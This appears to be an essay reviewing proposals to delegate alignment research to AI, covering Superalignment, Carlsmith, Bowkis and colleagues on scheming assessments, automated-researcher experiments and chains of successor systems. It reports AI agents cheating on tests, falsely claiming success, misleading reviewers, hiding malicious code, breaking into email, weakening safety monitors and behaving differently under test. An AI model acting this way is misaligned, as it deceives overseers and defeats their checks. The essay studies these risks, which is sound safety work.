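OpenAI adopted Leike's approach as an official programme in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The company set up a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) within four years. OpenAI acknowledged that existing alignment techniques relied on human supervision and would not work for such systems. The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) similarly summarised the plan as building a trustworthy researcher and using it to solve the rest of the problem.

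The team had three tasks in aligning this first researcher. First, it needed a training method that would work where people struggle to judge the results, and it planned to have AI systems help evaluate other AI systems. Second, it had to search the trained model for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in its internals. Third, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its techniques detected them. OpenAI counted the problem as solved only if the evidence would convince other machine-learning and safety researchers.

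An appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), one of the programme's papers, listed the plan's steps. Once a model is capable enough to automate machine-learning research, people align it well enough to do alignment research safely and productively. They validate it with the best tools available, have it work on aligning much smarter systems, and "bootstrap from here". The paper addressed the alignment of that first model by studying how a strong model behaves when a weaker one supervises it.

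The programme lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). It had promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Half a dozen sources told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that the team never received close to that and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, so it could have meant 5% a year or a small share at first and most of it in the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

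The team ended before anyone had built an automated researcher, so its end is little evidence of whether one could align later systems. It is more relevant to whether the work would happen in time. An AI researcher that could align a new method in a month with enough computing power might take years with a twentieth of it, so the argument relies partly on companies choosing to supply that power.

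### Carlsmith's case for automation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends the approach in more detail in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. People could work out how to build one using only human labour, or they could first build AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Borrowing Leike's term, he calls this AI an alignment MVP (minimum viable product).

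Carlsmith argues that if humans could align a superintelligence on their own, they could also do it by automating alignment research. Building an alignment MVP should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people capable of the second could build the MVP and finish the job with its help. People might also be able to build an alignment MVP without being able to align a superintelligence directly. If both approaches are feasible, he expects automation to be faster and more likely to succeed with the same resources. He also points out that nobody imagines people building superintelligence without AI assistance, so it is natural to plan for the same assistance with alignment.

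This is a strong argument for trying automation, but it compares only what people could achieve. A developer who has an alignment MVP might still use it too little or too late, which Carlsmith lists among the ways to fail. He also says that no amount of expert-level research might be enough. In that case, people would have to refrain from building superintelligence or find ways to enhance human researchers, for example by emulating human brains on computers. Automated research would still be useful for producing evidence of the danger.

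Carlsmith thinks AI will become good enough at alignment research before it is too late, because he expects any AI capable of escaping human control to be capable of top-level alignment research as well. Such an AI would probably need to solve alignment eventually for its own purposes, since it would want its successors to share its goals. If he is right, the ability will exist in time, but people will still have to get AI systems to use it on their behalf. They could fail because they can't evaluate the research, because the AI is secretly working against them, or because they don't put in enough time and money.

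He also distinguishes an alignment MVP from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer do anything useful to keep the research safe or good. People could let automated research run at its own pace and step in only when they noticed a problem. The argument for delegation does not require hand-off at the start, but as AI systems improve and speed up, human supervision may contribute less and slow research more.

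Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a scenario in which people have handed over to AI systems that do virtually all the work of building aligned successors, deal with outside threats, and make strategic decisions. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, favours handing over to AI about as capable as top human experts, because more capable systems would be harder to align and expert-level ones might already run more than 30 times as fast as people.

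The essay also makes "in time and at small cost" more precise by comparing the effort needed to keep successors aligned and competent enough for further delegation with the effort needed to make them more capable. The extra effort could be negligible or ten times the capabilities work. If the first systems are good enough, the author tentatively gives them a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month over outside threats. This estimate is encouraging for the delegation argument, but it is a judgment and assumes that people have already solved the hardest part.

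### The companies' plans

Google DeepMind expects to rely heavily on AI for its safety research. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe a gradual shift from AI tools that assist human researchers to AI that takes on increasingly complex tasks. They believe AI will ultimately have to do the vast majority of the thinking in AI safety, because people could not otherwise keep pace with its capabilities. They expect risk to be higher during the transition, when people may have to make important decisions quickly. Their approach does not mainly aim to produce an automated safety researcher, but they say developers could adapt it to do so.

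Shah and colleagues explicitly leave some problems for later. Their approach covers models that learn by gradient descent, up to the level of the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and sets aside new risks from superintelligence. They justify this partly by assuming that capabilities will not jump suddenly without a large increase in computing power or research effort. They also expect the current approach to AI to persist, because companies have invested heavily in hardware for it, many engineers have trained in it, and no mature alternative looks nearly as promising. They acknowledge that these reasons are not decisive. The advantage in human expertise, in particular, may not last long once AI systems do most of the research and can learn an unfamiliar approach quickly.

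After leaving OpenAI, Leike took the idea of an automated alignment researcher to Anthropic. His team has worked on how to align such a researcher, including how to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily judge and how to train a strong model under weaker supervision. After the Superalignment team ended, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead called for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop" in a statement that Kahn quoted. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would pay much more attention to models under development than to theories about making later, more powerful ones safe. That approach also leaves future methods for later, but it doesn't specify whether people or AI will align them.

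By 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute could call automated alignment research a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, model it as a series of agents. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers to find ways of aligning Agent N+1. Together they estimate

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence),

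where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which joins the effort to align Agent N+2. People do a smaller share of the work each time. The series can only begin safely if Agent 0 is not scheming.

Agent N and its human colleagues may also find no way to align Agent N+1, and delegation can't help if no way exists. Bowkis and colleagues note that people would at least know about the failure and could decide not to deploy the new agent. They are more concerned that the research could contain mistakes that nobody notices.

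The hope behind the series is that if each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, its predecessor will be able to do the extra research needed to align it. New learning methods make this less certain, because a large change in method can come with only a small gain in capability. Adding search to the model that predicts camera recordings, for instance, might create the tampering problem while improving results only modestly at first. Agent N's experience of aligning systems like itself might then be a poor guide to aligning Agent N+1, even though the two score almost the same on every test.

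## Whether AI can tell that a new method is safe

Inventing a stronger learning method is a different skill from telling whether it produces aligned systems. An AI researcher could run the planner that searches for good-looking camera recordings on the same tasks as an older planner and show that it does better, but this wouldn't reveal whether the new planner had tampered with the cameras. The second premise of the delegation argument requires AI to be at least as good as people at both designing successors and judging them, and most of the doubt is about the judging.

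### Why capabilities are easier to check

Wei Dai stated this doubt in general terms in a reply to Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research. He argued that researchers can eventually correct capabilities research against objective measures, which might be AI revenue at first and later the world's production of chips and electricity. People can evaluate alignment only with their own judgment, which may be faulty. A capabilities team whose training run goes wrong can also fix the problem and start another, while a failure of alignment may leave nobody able to try again. Dai concluded that capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate, in which case no amount of effort to automate alignment research would remove the difference. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible.

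The asymmetry is weaker for failures that people notice in time to fix. If a chatbot flatters its users, for example, the developer can retrain it. Dai's argument applies most strongly to failures that stay hidden until a system is powerful enough to do serious harm, because developers might have no clear evidence of the problem before it causes a catastrophe.

*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that safety research is not drastically different from research in other fields, but gives two related reasons why it might be harder to automate. Researchers can't safely test their techniques on a superintelligence, and alignment may depend more on conceptual breakthroughs, which could be harder to get from an AI than routine experiments.

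Carlsmith finds some comfort in the same comparison. An AI that flatters its evaluators or games its tests will also do bad capabilities research and bad biology, so companies have a commercial reason to solve these problems. But he doesn't think they will necessarily solve them in time. Developers might automate AI research first and turn to fields like biology only when their systems are far more powerful and more likely to be scheming. Mistakes in alignment can also do more harm than a bug that wastes money on a training run, because a flaw in the evidence that a system is safe could lead people to deploy a dangerous one.

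### Automating the checkable work first

Carlsmith's main reply to the problem of faulty judgment is that much alignment research doesn't depend on judgment alone. He sorts research by how people evaluate it, and alignment research includes every kind.

| How people evaluate the work | Example from alignment research |
|---|---|
| They see whether a score improves | Reducing how often a model cheats on coding tests |
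| They use experiments or proofs | Finding that penalising bad intentions in a model's written reasoning hides cheating without removing it |
| They can only think and argue about it | Deciding which dangers a safety argument has to cover |

He uses "conceptual research" to mean work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. His typical examples are philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, where people have a poor record of reaching agreement. The term depends on how the work can be checked, not on how much thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions.

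Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first, then using a great deal of that research to improve how people evaluate conceptual work. In one experiment, researchers would keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce those results with the system's help, perhaps by having copies of it debate each other or by breaking the problem into smaller ones. If they usually succeeded, the technique would have helped people evaluate work outside their expertise. In another experiment, researchers would plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure how many more of the mistakes readers found with AI assistance.

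Researchers could also study the system that produces the work. Suppose they can check physics problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third, harder level. They could train an AI on the easiest level and see whether it stays reliable at the next, which would be some evidence about how it will behave on problems they can't check. This test fails if the AI is scheming, since it could choose to behave well only where people can check its work.

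Building an AI that can be trusted with conceptual research might itself take conceptual breakthroughs, which would make the approach circular. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that a large amount of the kind of empirical work people already do will be enough to produce an expert-level AI alignment researcher without such breakthroughs. He accepts that judging whether that AI is safe would still be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

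Another commenter on the essay pointed out that people can often verify a gap in an analysis once an AI has identified it, but they can't verify an AI's report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that the same problem arises when asking AI for good suggestions in any field, such as a better neural network design. The difficulty is comparable, but developers only lose some performance if an AI overlooks a better design, whereas the entire safety assessment may be worthless if it overlooks one way in which a new learning method can go wrong.

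### How honest research could mislead

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues examined how Agent N and its human colleagues combine their evidence into an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Developers need this assessment to show low risk and to be well calibrated, so that if many agents were each given a 1% risk of scheming, about one in a hundred would turn out to be scheming. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if Agent N isn't scheming.

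Their argument depends on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has a clear test of success, such as whether a proof is valid or a program runs. A fuzzy task has no such test, so fallible people or systems have to judge the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

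Researchers can't put an advanced AI in a position to cause a disaster and watch what it does. They have to use proxies for its alignment, such as tests of honesty, experiments on models that they have deliberately made misaligned, and readings of a network's internal activity, and then judge how much each proxy reveals about the system they care about. They also have to judge how to combine the results and which lines of research to pursue. Tasks that look clear-cut also require such judgments. For example, an agent searching for bad behaviour in a model has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situations to construct and how to interpret an ambiguous response.

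Scientists have often made bad judgments that later work corrected. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 forced them to give up the idea. Physicists could be wrong about this for decades without serious harm, but if developers trust an overly optimistic safety assessment, they may deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

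Human researchers face these problems too, and the second premise requires AI only to do as well as they do. Bowkis and colleagues therefore give several reasons why errors in automated research may be harder to catch. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under a filename that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Agents can produce more research than people can review carefully, and some of it may eventually rest on arguments that no human can follow. Once agents also design the measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect every later study that relies on it.

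Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests of current AI systems in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. These errors were easy to identify because the tasks were impossible, so any report of success had to be false. A reviewer who doesn't know whether an alignment problem has a solution can't identify false reports this way.

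### Evidence that fails together

An assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. If the papers share an assumption that turns out to be false, they all lose their value.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that the agent is scheming. Each paper is certain to report a favourable result if it isn't, and has a 50% chance of doing so if it is. If the papers are independent, the chance that a scheming agent would pass all ten is 1 in 1,024, and ten favourable papers reduce the estimated risk to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers share a false assumption, in which case they would all be favourable whatever the agent was like. The probability of ten favourable papers, given a scheming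 agent, is then

0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 ≈ 0.101,

and the estimated risk is 0.101/(1 + 0.101), or about 9%. This is some ninety times the first figure. Another thousand papers with the same assumption would leave the risk at about 9%, so the speed of automated research is no help here unless some of it tests the assumption.

Research by copies of one agent is especially likely to share assumptions, because the copies have the same weights and learned from the same data. Human reviewers also share biases. Some connections between papers are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique to read a network, but others may be unknown, and new ones can appear suddenly. If Agent N+1 learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't will fail at once. Many studies might also rely on a model writing out its reasoning in English, and a new learning method that produced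 models with no written reasoning would undermine all of them.

Developers could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, which would make the evidence easier to combine. But they would then have to trust the agent's judgment about which papers matter, and judging that is another fuzzy task.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI errors will be harder to catch than human ones, but they have not measured this. Agents are easier to study than humans in some ways, since people can run the same agent a thousand times, plant errors in its material and count how many it finds. Even so, their argument is a serious problem for the case for delegation, because good motives and strong research skills may not be enough.

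### Possible remedies

More training on human approval won't solve the problem, since people approve of some wrong answers. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two alternatives. One is to train agents on related tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over. For instance, an agent might become good at designing new honesty tests by learning to predict the results of existing ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict the results of bad tests. Researchers also can't directly measure whether the skill has carried over, because they can't check the agent's work on the harder task.

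The alternative is scalable oversight, a family of techniques for breaking up hard judgments that includes iterated amplification and debate between AI systems. Some parts would still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to Agent N+1, but breaking up the task helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. Existing techniques also lack a good way to combine answers that are probabilities that depend on one another. Safety engineers sometimes use Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each claim depends on others. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that such methods might help, although a diagram can include only the dependencies that somebody has thought of.

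They also propose ways to measure progress. Researchers could use problems that experts can check but non-experts can't, and measure how much a technique helps the non-experts. They could use completed research published after an agent's training data ends. One team could prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI assistance. A more unusual idea is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, then score these by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have less to read and fewer hidden connections to worry about.

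Several of these experiments closely resemble Carlsmith's, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. Carlsmith expects automated empirical research to help greatly in making the remaining work checkable. Bowkis and colleagues want the same research done, but say progress on training agents for these tasks has been minimal and current oversight techniques aren't suited to combining evidence.

### An automated study of weak supervision

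Experiments in 2026 showed how much AI can do when a task is well defined. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weaker model stands in for people who must one day supervise AI smarter than they are. Each copy could propose ideas, run experiments and share its findings with the others.

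Wen and colleagues scored each idea by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (S − W)/(C − W),

where W is the weak model's score, C is the score that the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers, and S is its score under the new method. If W were 60% and C were 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean a score of about 65%, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean just over 79%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and reached a PGR of about 0.23. The AI agents reached about 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing, or $22 per agent per hour.

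The methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where it still did twice as well as the human baseline. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the model worse at coding. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspected they hadn't extracted a good enough signal from the larger model, and they had tested only one simple way of extracting it.

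The agents also found ways to cheat that the researchers had not predicted. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the weak model. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some worked out correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

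Some of the shortcuts in mathematics and coding also worked on harder problems that the researchers had set aside to test whether methods generalised. Passing such a test therefore doesn't prove that a method does what its designers wanted. Wen and colleagues recommend trying the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

### Repairing ten known failures

In a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 repair ten faults in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs), inventing claims that a source doesn't support, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

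Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They began with a literature survey compiled by other AI agents. Each agent then proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results and trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the model and posted the result for all five to see. The agents weren't allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and another AI read their code to enforce this.

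Chen and colleagues scored the new method on each benchmark by the fraction it closed of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. For each fault, they took the geometric mean of these fractions across three to five benchmarks. A geometric mean is zero if any of the fractions is zero, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting one benchmark.

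The agents improved the model on all ten faults. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For each fault, the leading methods also beat the untreated models on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept their advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and usually did better in Petri, a tool in which one AI invents scenarios and converses with another to draw out bad behaviour. Agents that worked on just one benchmark didn't get results that generalised, so the variety of benchmarks appears to have been important.

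To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each published on at least one of the faults. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting new groups of agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

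This comparison is biased towards the agents. The people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents' best score was the highest of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well partly by luck. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, compared with an average of 20% for the human ideas. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues take the result to support a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them. The search is cheap because an agent costs about $4 an hour, whereas Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour.

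### Costs and limits of the repairs

An aligned system also has to be competitive, and the results on this are less clear. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that caused a statistically clear drop in general knowledge, mathematics or the ability to follow instructions. According to the web version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the tests were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten final models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single drop was conclusive, but a drop in all ten suggests that the methods do weaken this ability. A developer might not accept a loss of that size.

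Chen and colleagues also tried an arrangement much closer to delegation, with a weaker model aligning a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After more than 50 attempts, it found a set of about 2,400 training examples that raised the alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little data, but the score came from the same kind of Petri audit on which Sonnet was trying to raise the score, and it covered only the ten faults. The two models were also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on an index of general capability.

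A monitor later found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the AI that reviewed proposals. None of the 39 became a method that the study reported. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring or select only its best runs.

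Chen and colleagues list other limits. Benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have produced better ideas than the 28 participants. The findings may also not extend to the open-ended work that concerns Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues regard their own task as comparatively safe to automate because success is measured on benchmarks chosen in advance.

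### From known failures to unfamiliar methods

The two studies are good evidence that AI can search for repairs at least as well as people when a failure is known and measurable. Adapting alignment to an unfamiliar learning method also requires discovering how the method goes wrong, finding a way to measure the problem, and judging whether other problems remain after the repair. In both studies, people chose the problem and the measure before the agents started, and the agents worked with familiar neural networks and training techniques. In the experiment on Opus 4.8, Sonnet could change only the training data.

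The agents relied heavily on earlier research. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the proposals for reducing sycophancy used one published technique, and 95% of those for reducing power seeking used a single family of methods. When the researchers removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the best method closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. This difference is only suggestive because they ran each condition once, but a new learning method would have little or no literature to survey. On two of the faults, however, the agents switched to a different kind of training once it worked better. The researchers also tried accepting only proposals that another model rated as novel. The resulting method did much better in the audit for power seeking but worse in the one for sycophancy.

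A flawed benchmark can become more dangerous as an agent tries more training methods. Suppose an agent tries to align the planner using a benchmark that rates camera recordings, and 2% of the possible training methods teach the planner to tamper with the cameras convincingly. If the agent tries 150 methods at random, the chance that at least one of them teaches tampering is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%, compared with about 6% for a person who tries three. The method that teaches tampering may well get the highest score on the benchmark.

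Developers could use the agents' talent for finding loopholes to test a new benchmark. Before anyone optimised against it, they could reward a separate group of agents for finding ways to score well on it without being aligned. Wen and colleagues' agents found several flaws that the researchers had missed, so this might well improve the benchmark, though it couldn't establish that no flaws remained.

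Small experiments will also reveal some of a new method's failures, but others may not appear at that scale. Chen and colleagues warn that a failure may have no benchmark because it is new, or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that early successes might leave little margin for error if conditions suddenly change. A new learning method could cause such a change.

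A more direct test of the second premise would give agents an unfamiliar learning method with a serious flaw. Researchers would already understand the flaw, but it would have been discovered after the agents' training data ends. The agents would have to find it without a benchmark or a hint, then measure and repair it. Human researchers who hadn't heard of the flaw could attempt the same task for comparison. Some of the cases could come from the completed research projects that Bowkis and colleagues want to use as tests. Success in many cases would be much better evidence than higher scores on known failures, although every case would involve a flaw that people had eventually recognised.

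## Whether alignment passes from one system to the next

An AI researcher that can find flaws in an unfamiliar learning method is useful only if it reports them honestly and repairs them on people's behalf. The delegation argument therefore needs a first system that developers have aligned using present methods and that wants its successors to be aligned with the same people.

### The first system in the chain

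Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, doubts that developers could align the first system in a scheme like Christiano's. In a written exchange with Christiano, he argued that an AI able to build aligned successors better than gradient descent can must already be very intelligent. He wrote that a person with an IQ of 100 wouldn't build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years. The first system would therefore be dangerous itself, and developers would have to align it with only gradient descent, before they had an aligned system to find a better method.

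Yudkowsky's doubt is partly about what gradient descent produces. He expected training on human-labelled examples to give a system that mostly does what people meant but has "weird squiggles", where inputs that look ordinary to people make it go wrong. Image classifiers have this fault and can mislabel a photograph after a change too small for a person to notice. He didn't think more computing power would remove such faults, and he expected a powerful system to run into them often, because effective ways of achieving a goal tend to be unusual. A first AI with these faults might also have goals of its own, which gradient descent does not, and it would be in charge of training the second.

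Yudkowsky was also suspicious of using a chain of systems to reach something nobody knows how to build directly. He compared this to joining birds into larger and larger platforms in the hope of getting an aeroplane, which won't work, whereas people who understand aerodynamics can build one.

Christiano replied that the scheme doesn't have to work on the first try, because developers can run many experiments and build scaled-down systems whose failure would not be catastrophic. He compared the work to writing an encryption library. It takes time to get the library working and more time to get through the first few attempts to scale it up, but after that people can keep their messages secure against faster computers by running the same algorithms with larger settings. He put the chance that alignment scales in this way at more than a third, and thought Yudkowsky put it below a tenth. He also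 saw a significant chance that alignment would need a lot of continuing, improvised work.

The comparison with encryption is weakest for new learning methods, because the library's developers know in advance which setting to increase, while a new method may need a new algorithm. Yudkowsky's comparison of IQs, however, assumes a large step in ability from one system to the next. When Claude Sonnet 5 improved the alignment of an early Claude Opus 4.8, the two models were almost equal in ability. A system evidently doesn't have to be far ahead of its successor to do some useful work on it, at least when people have already identified the faults.

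### How well aligned present systems are

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) considered most current language models "pretty well aligned". He thought it would be a close call whether to trust the considered wishes of Claude 3 Opus or those of a median human, and said he would probably pick Claude. He was still very worried about later models.

Christiano was gloomier in the Hinton Lectures, which he gave in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. One of his reasons applies directly to the first system. Models are learning to game the grading used in training on human feedback, a method Christiano helped invent. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) explains that this training rewards a model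 for getting a high score, which isn't the same as wanting to help.

Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and tried to hide what it had done from the project's maintainer. According to Field, it also created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and it broke into the maintainer's email. In October, OpenAI had reported cases of its own agents weakening its safety monitoring.

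Incidents like these don't show that every current system is misaligned, and people did catch them. But Christiano also warned that AI systems can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence of alignment than it would be if systems couldn't recognise tests.

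Christiano still sees delegation as the main hope. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will work out the solution while they are rapidly improving one another. The systems that start this work may have learned in training to look good to a grader.

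### Multiplying the risk at each step

Suppose developers align the first system. The argument that later systems will also be aligned resembles a proof by induction, which shows that something is true of the first case and that whenever it is true of one case, it is true of the next. The second part is certain in mathematics, but each AI system passes on its alignment only with some probability p. If the steps are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is pⁿ.

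With p = 0.999, the chain has a 99% chance of staying aligned for ten steps and a 90% chance for a hundred. With p = 0.99, those chances fall to 90% and 37%. A risk that seems small for one successor can therefore be unacceptable for a long series.

Christiano thinks this calculation is too pessimistic because there are few steps, failures are correlated, and earlier systems can watch later ones. If ten improvements of 30% are enough to make earlier work obsolete, the figures for ten steps matter more than those for a hundred.

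Correlation between steps can greatly affect the chance that a chain of systems stays aligned. Suppose a technique either works at every step or fails at the first, and people think there is a 90% chance that it works. The chain then has a 90% chance of staying aligned, whether it runs for ten steps or a hundred. If the steps were independent and each had a 90% chance of success, the chance of staying aligned for ten steps would be only about 35%.

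Having each system monitor its successor also helps. If each successor has a 1% chance of being misaligned, but its predecessor catches nine out of ten such failures in time for developers to correct them, the risk per step falls to 0.1%. The chance of getting through a hundred steps without an uncorrected failure rises from 37% to 90%. But systems similar enough for their successes to go together are also likely to share blind spots, so developers who rely on monitoring would do better with monitors that differ from the system being monitored.

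Developers could also choose smaller steps, which should be easier to check, but this helps only up to a point. Nobody knows the true figures, but suppose that covering some distance in a single step carries a 10% risk, that this risk is proportional to the square of the step's size, and that every handover adds a fixed risk of 0.1%. One large step then has a total risk of about 10%. Ten smaller steps have a risk of 0.2% each, or about 2% altogether. A hundred tiny steps bring the total back to about 10%, nearly all of it from the handovers.

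### Faults that every system preserves

The chain can also fail when every handover succeeds. In *ALBA*, Armstrong imagines a measure of reward that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in a few unusual ones that people have thought of. The first AI learns this measure and passes it to a more capable successor, which does the same. Eventually one system is powerful enough to take over, and it pushes the world into extraordinary circumstances where the measure no longer matches human happiness. Its predecessor fully agrees with this. In Armstrong's view, the fault was there from the start and became harmful only because the systems grew more powerful.

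A commenter on a related discussion gave a simpler example. Suppose an AI doesn't care how much energy it uses, and each new version has the same values but uses ten times as much energy as the last. If the first version uses one watt, nobody has any reason to complain for several generations. After ten improvements, it uses ten gigawatts, about as much as ten large power stations produce. After nineteen, it would need more than fifty times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

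Christiano agreed with Armstrong that "aligned" has to mean more than behaving well at a system's present level of power. An aligned system must also judge more capable systems in a way that preserves alignment, and pass on that way of judging. Armstrong accepted that this property would pass by induction from each system to the next, but found it much less intuitive than ordinary niceness. People would have to ensure that the first, fairly weak system and every stronger system it approved had the property. He suspected that any such property would probably break down along the way, be too narrow to make a system safe, or already include everything people value, in which case the chain of systems would add nothing.

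### Systems that help to correct themselves

Christiano is optimistic about inherited faults mainly because of corrigibility, the disposition to help people notice and correct a system's mistakes, or at least not to resist correction. An agent normally prefers successors that share its own preferences. In a passage quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, he wrote that if the agent has a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, the distortion will probably persist or grow. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would like the next system to be more accurate about them.

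Christiano concluded that developers need only build a system that is close enough to corrigible. He called the range of good starting points a basin of attraction, because systems inside it move towards the centre. A chain of corrigible systems would therefore tend to correct small errors instead of letting them grow.

A simple formula shows how much this could help. Let dₙ be the error in the nth system, and suppose each handover adds one unit of new error while the system corrects a fraction c of the error it inherited:

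dₙ₊₁ = (1 − c)dₙ + 1.

If each handover from one system to the next adds one unit of error, a chain that starts with no error and never corrects any has 100 units after 100 handovers. If each system corrects half of the error it inherits, the total stays below two units. Correction therefore reduces error far more than making each handover modestly more accurate would.

Yudkowsky doubted that training could easily make an AI system defer to people whose values are very different from its own. He compared such a system to a superintelligence that believes 51 is a prime number however much it learns. Such a mind is probably possible, but almost everything else it knows about arithmetic would tend to push it towards the truth, that 51 is 3 × 17. He thought deference would be similarly hard to maintain in a system that became intelligent enough to examine its own reasoning.

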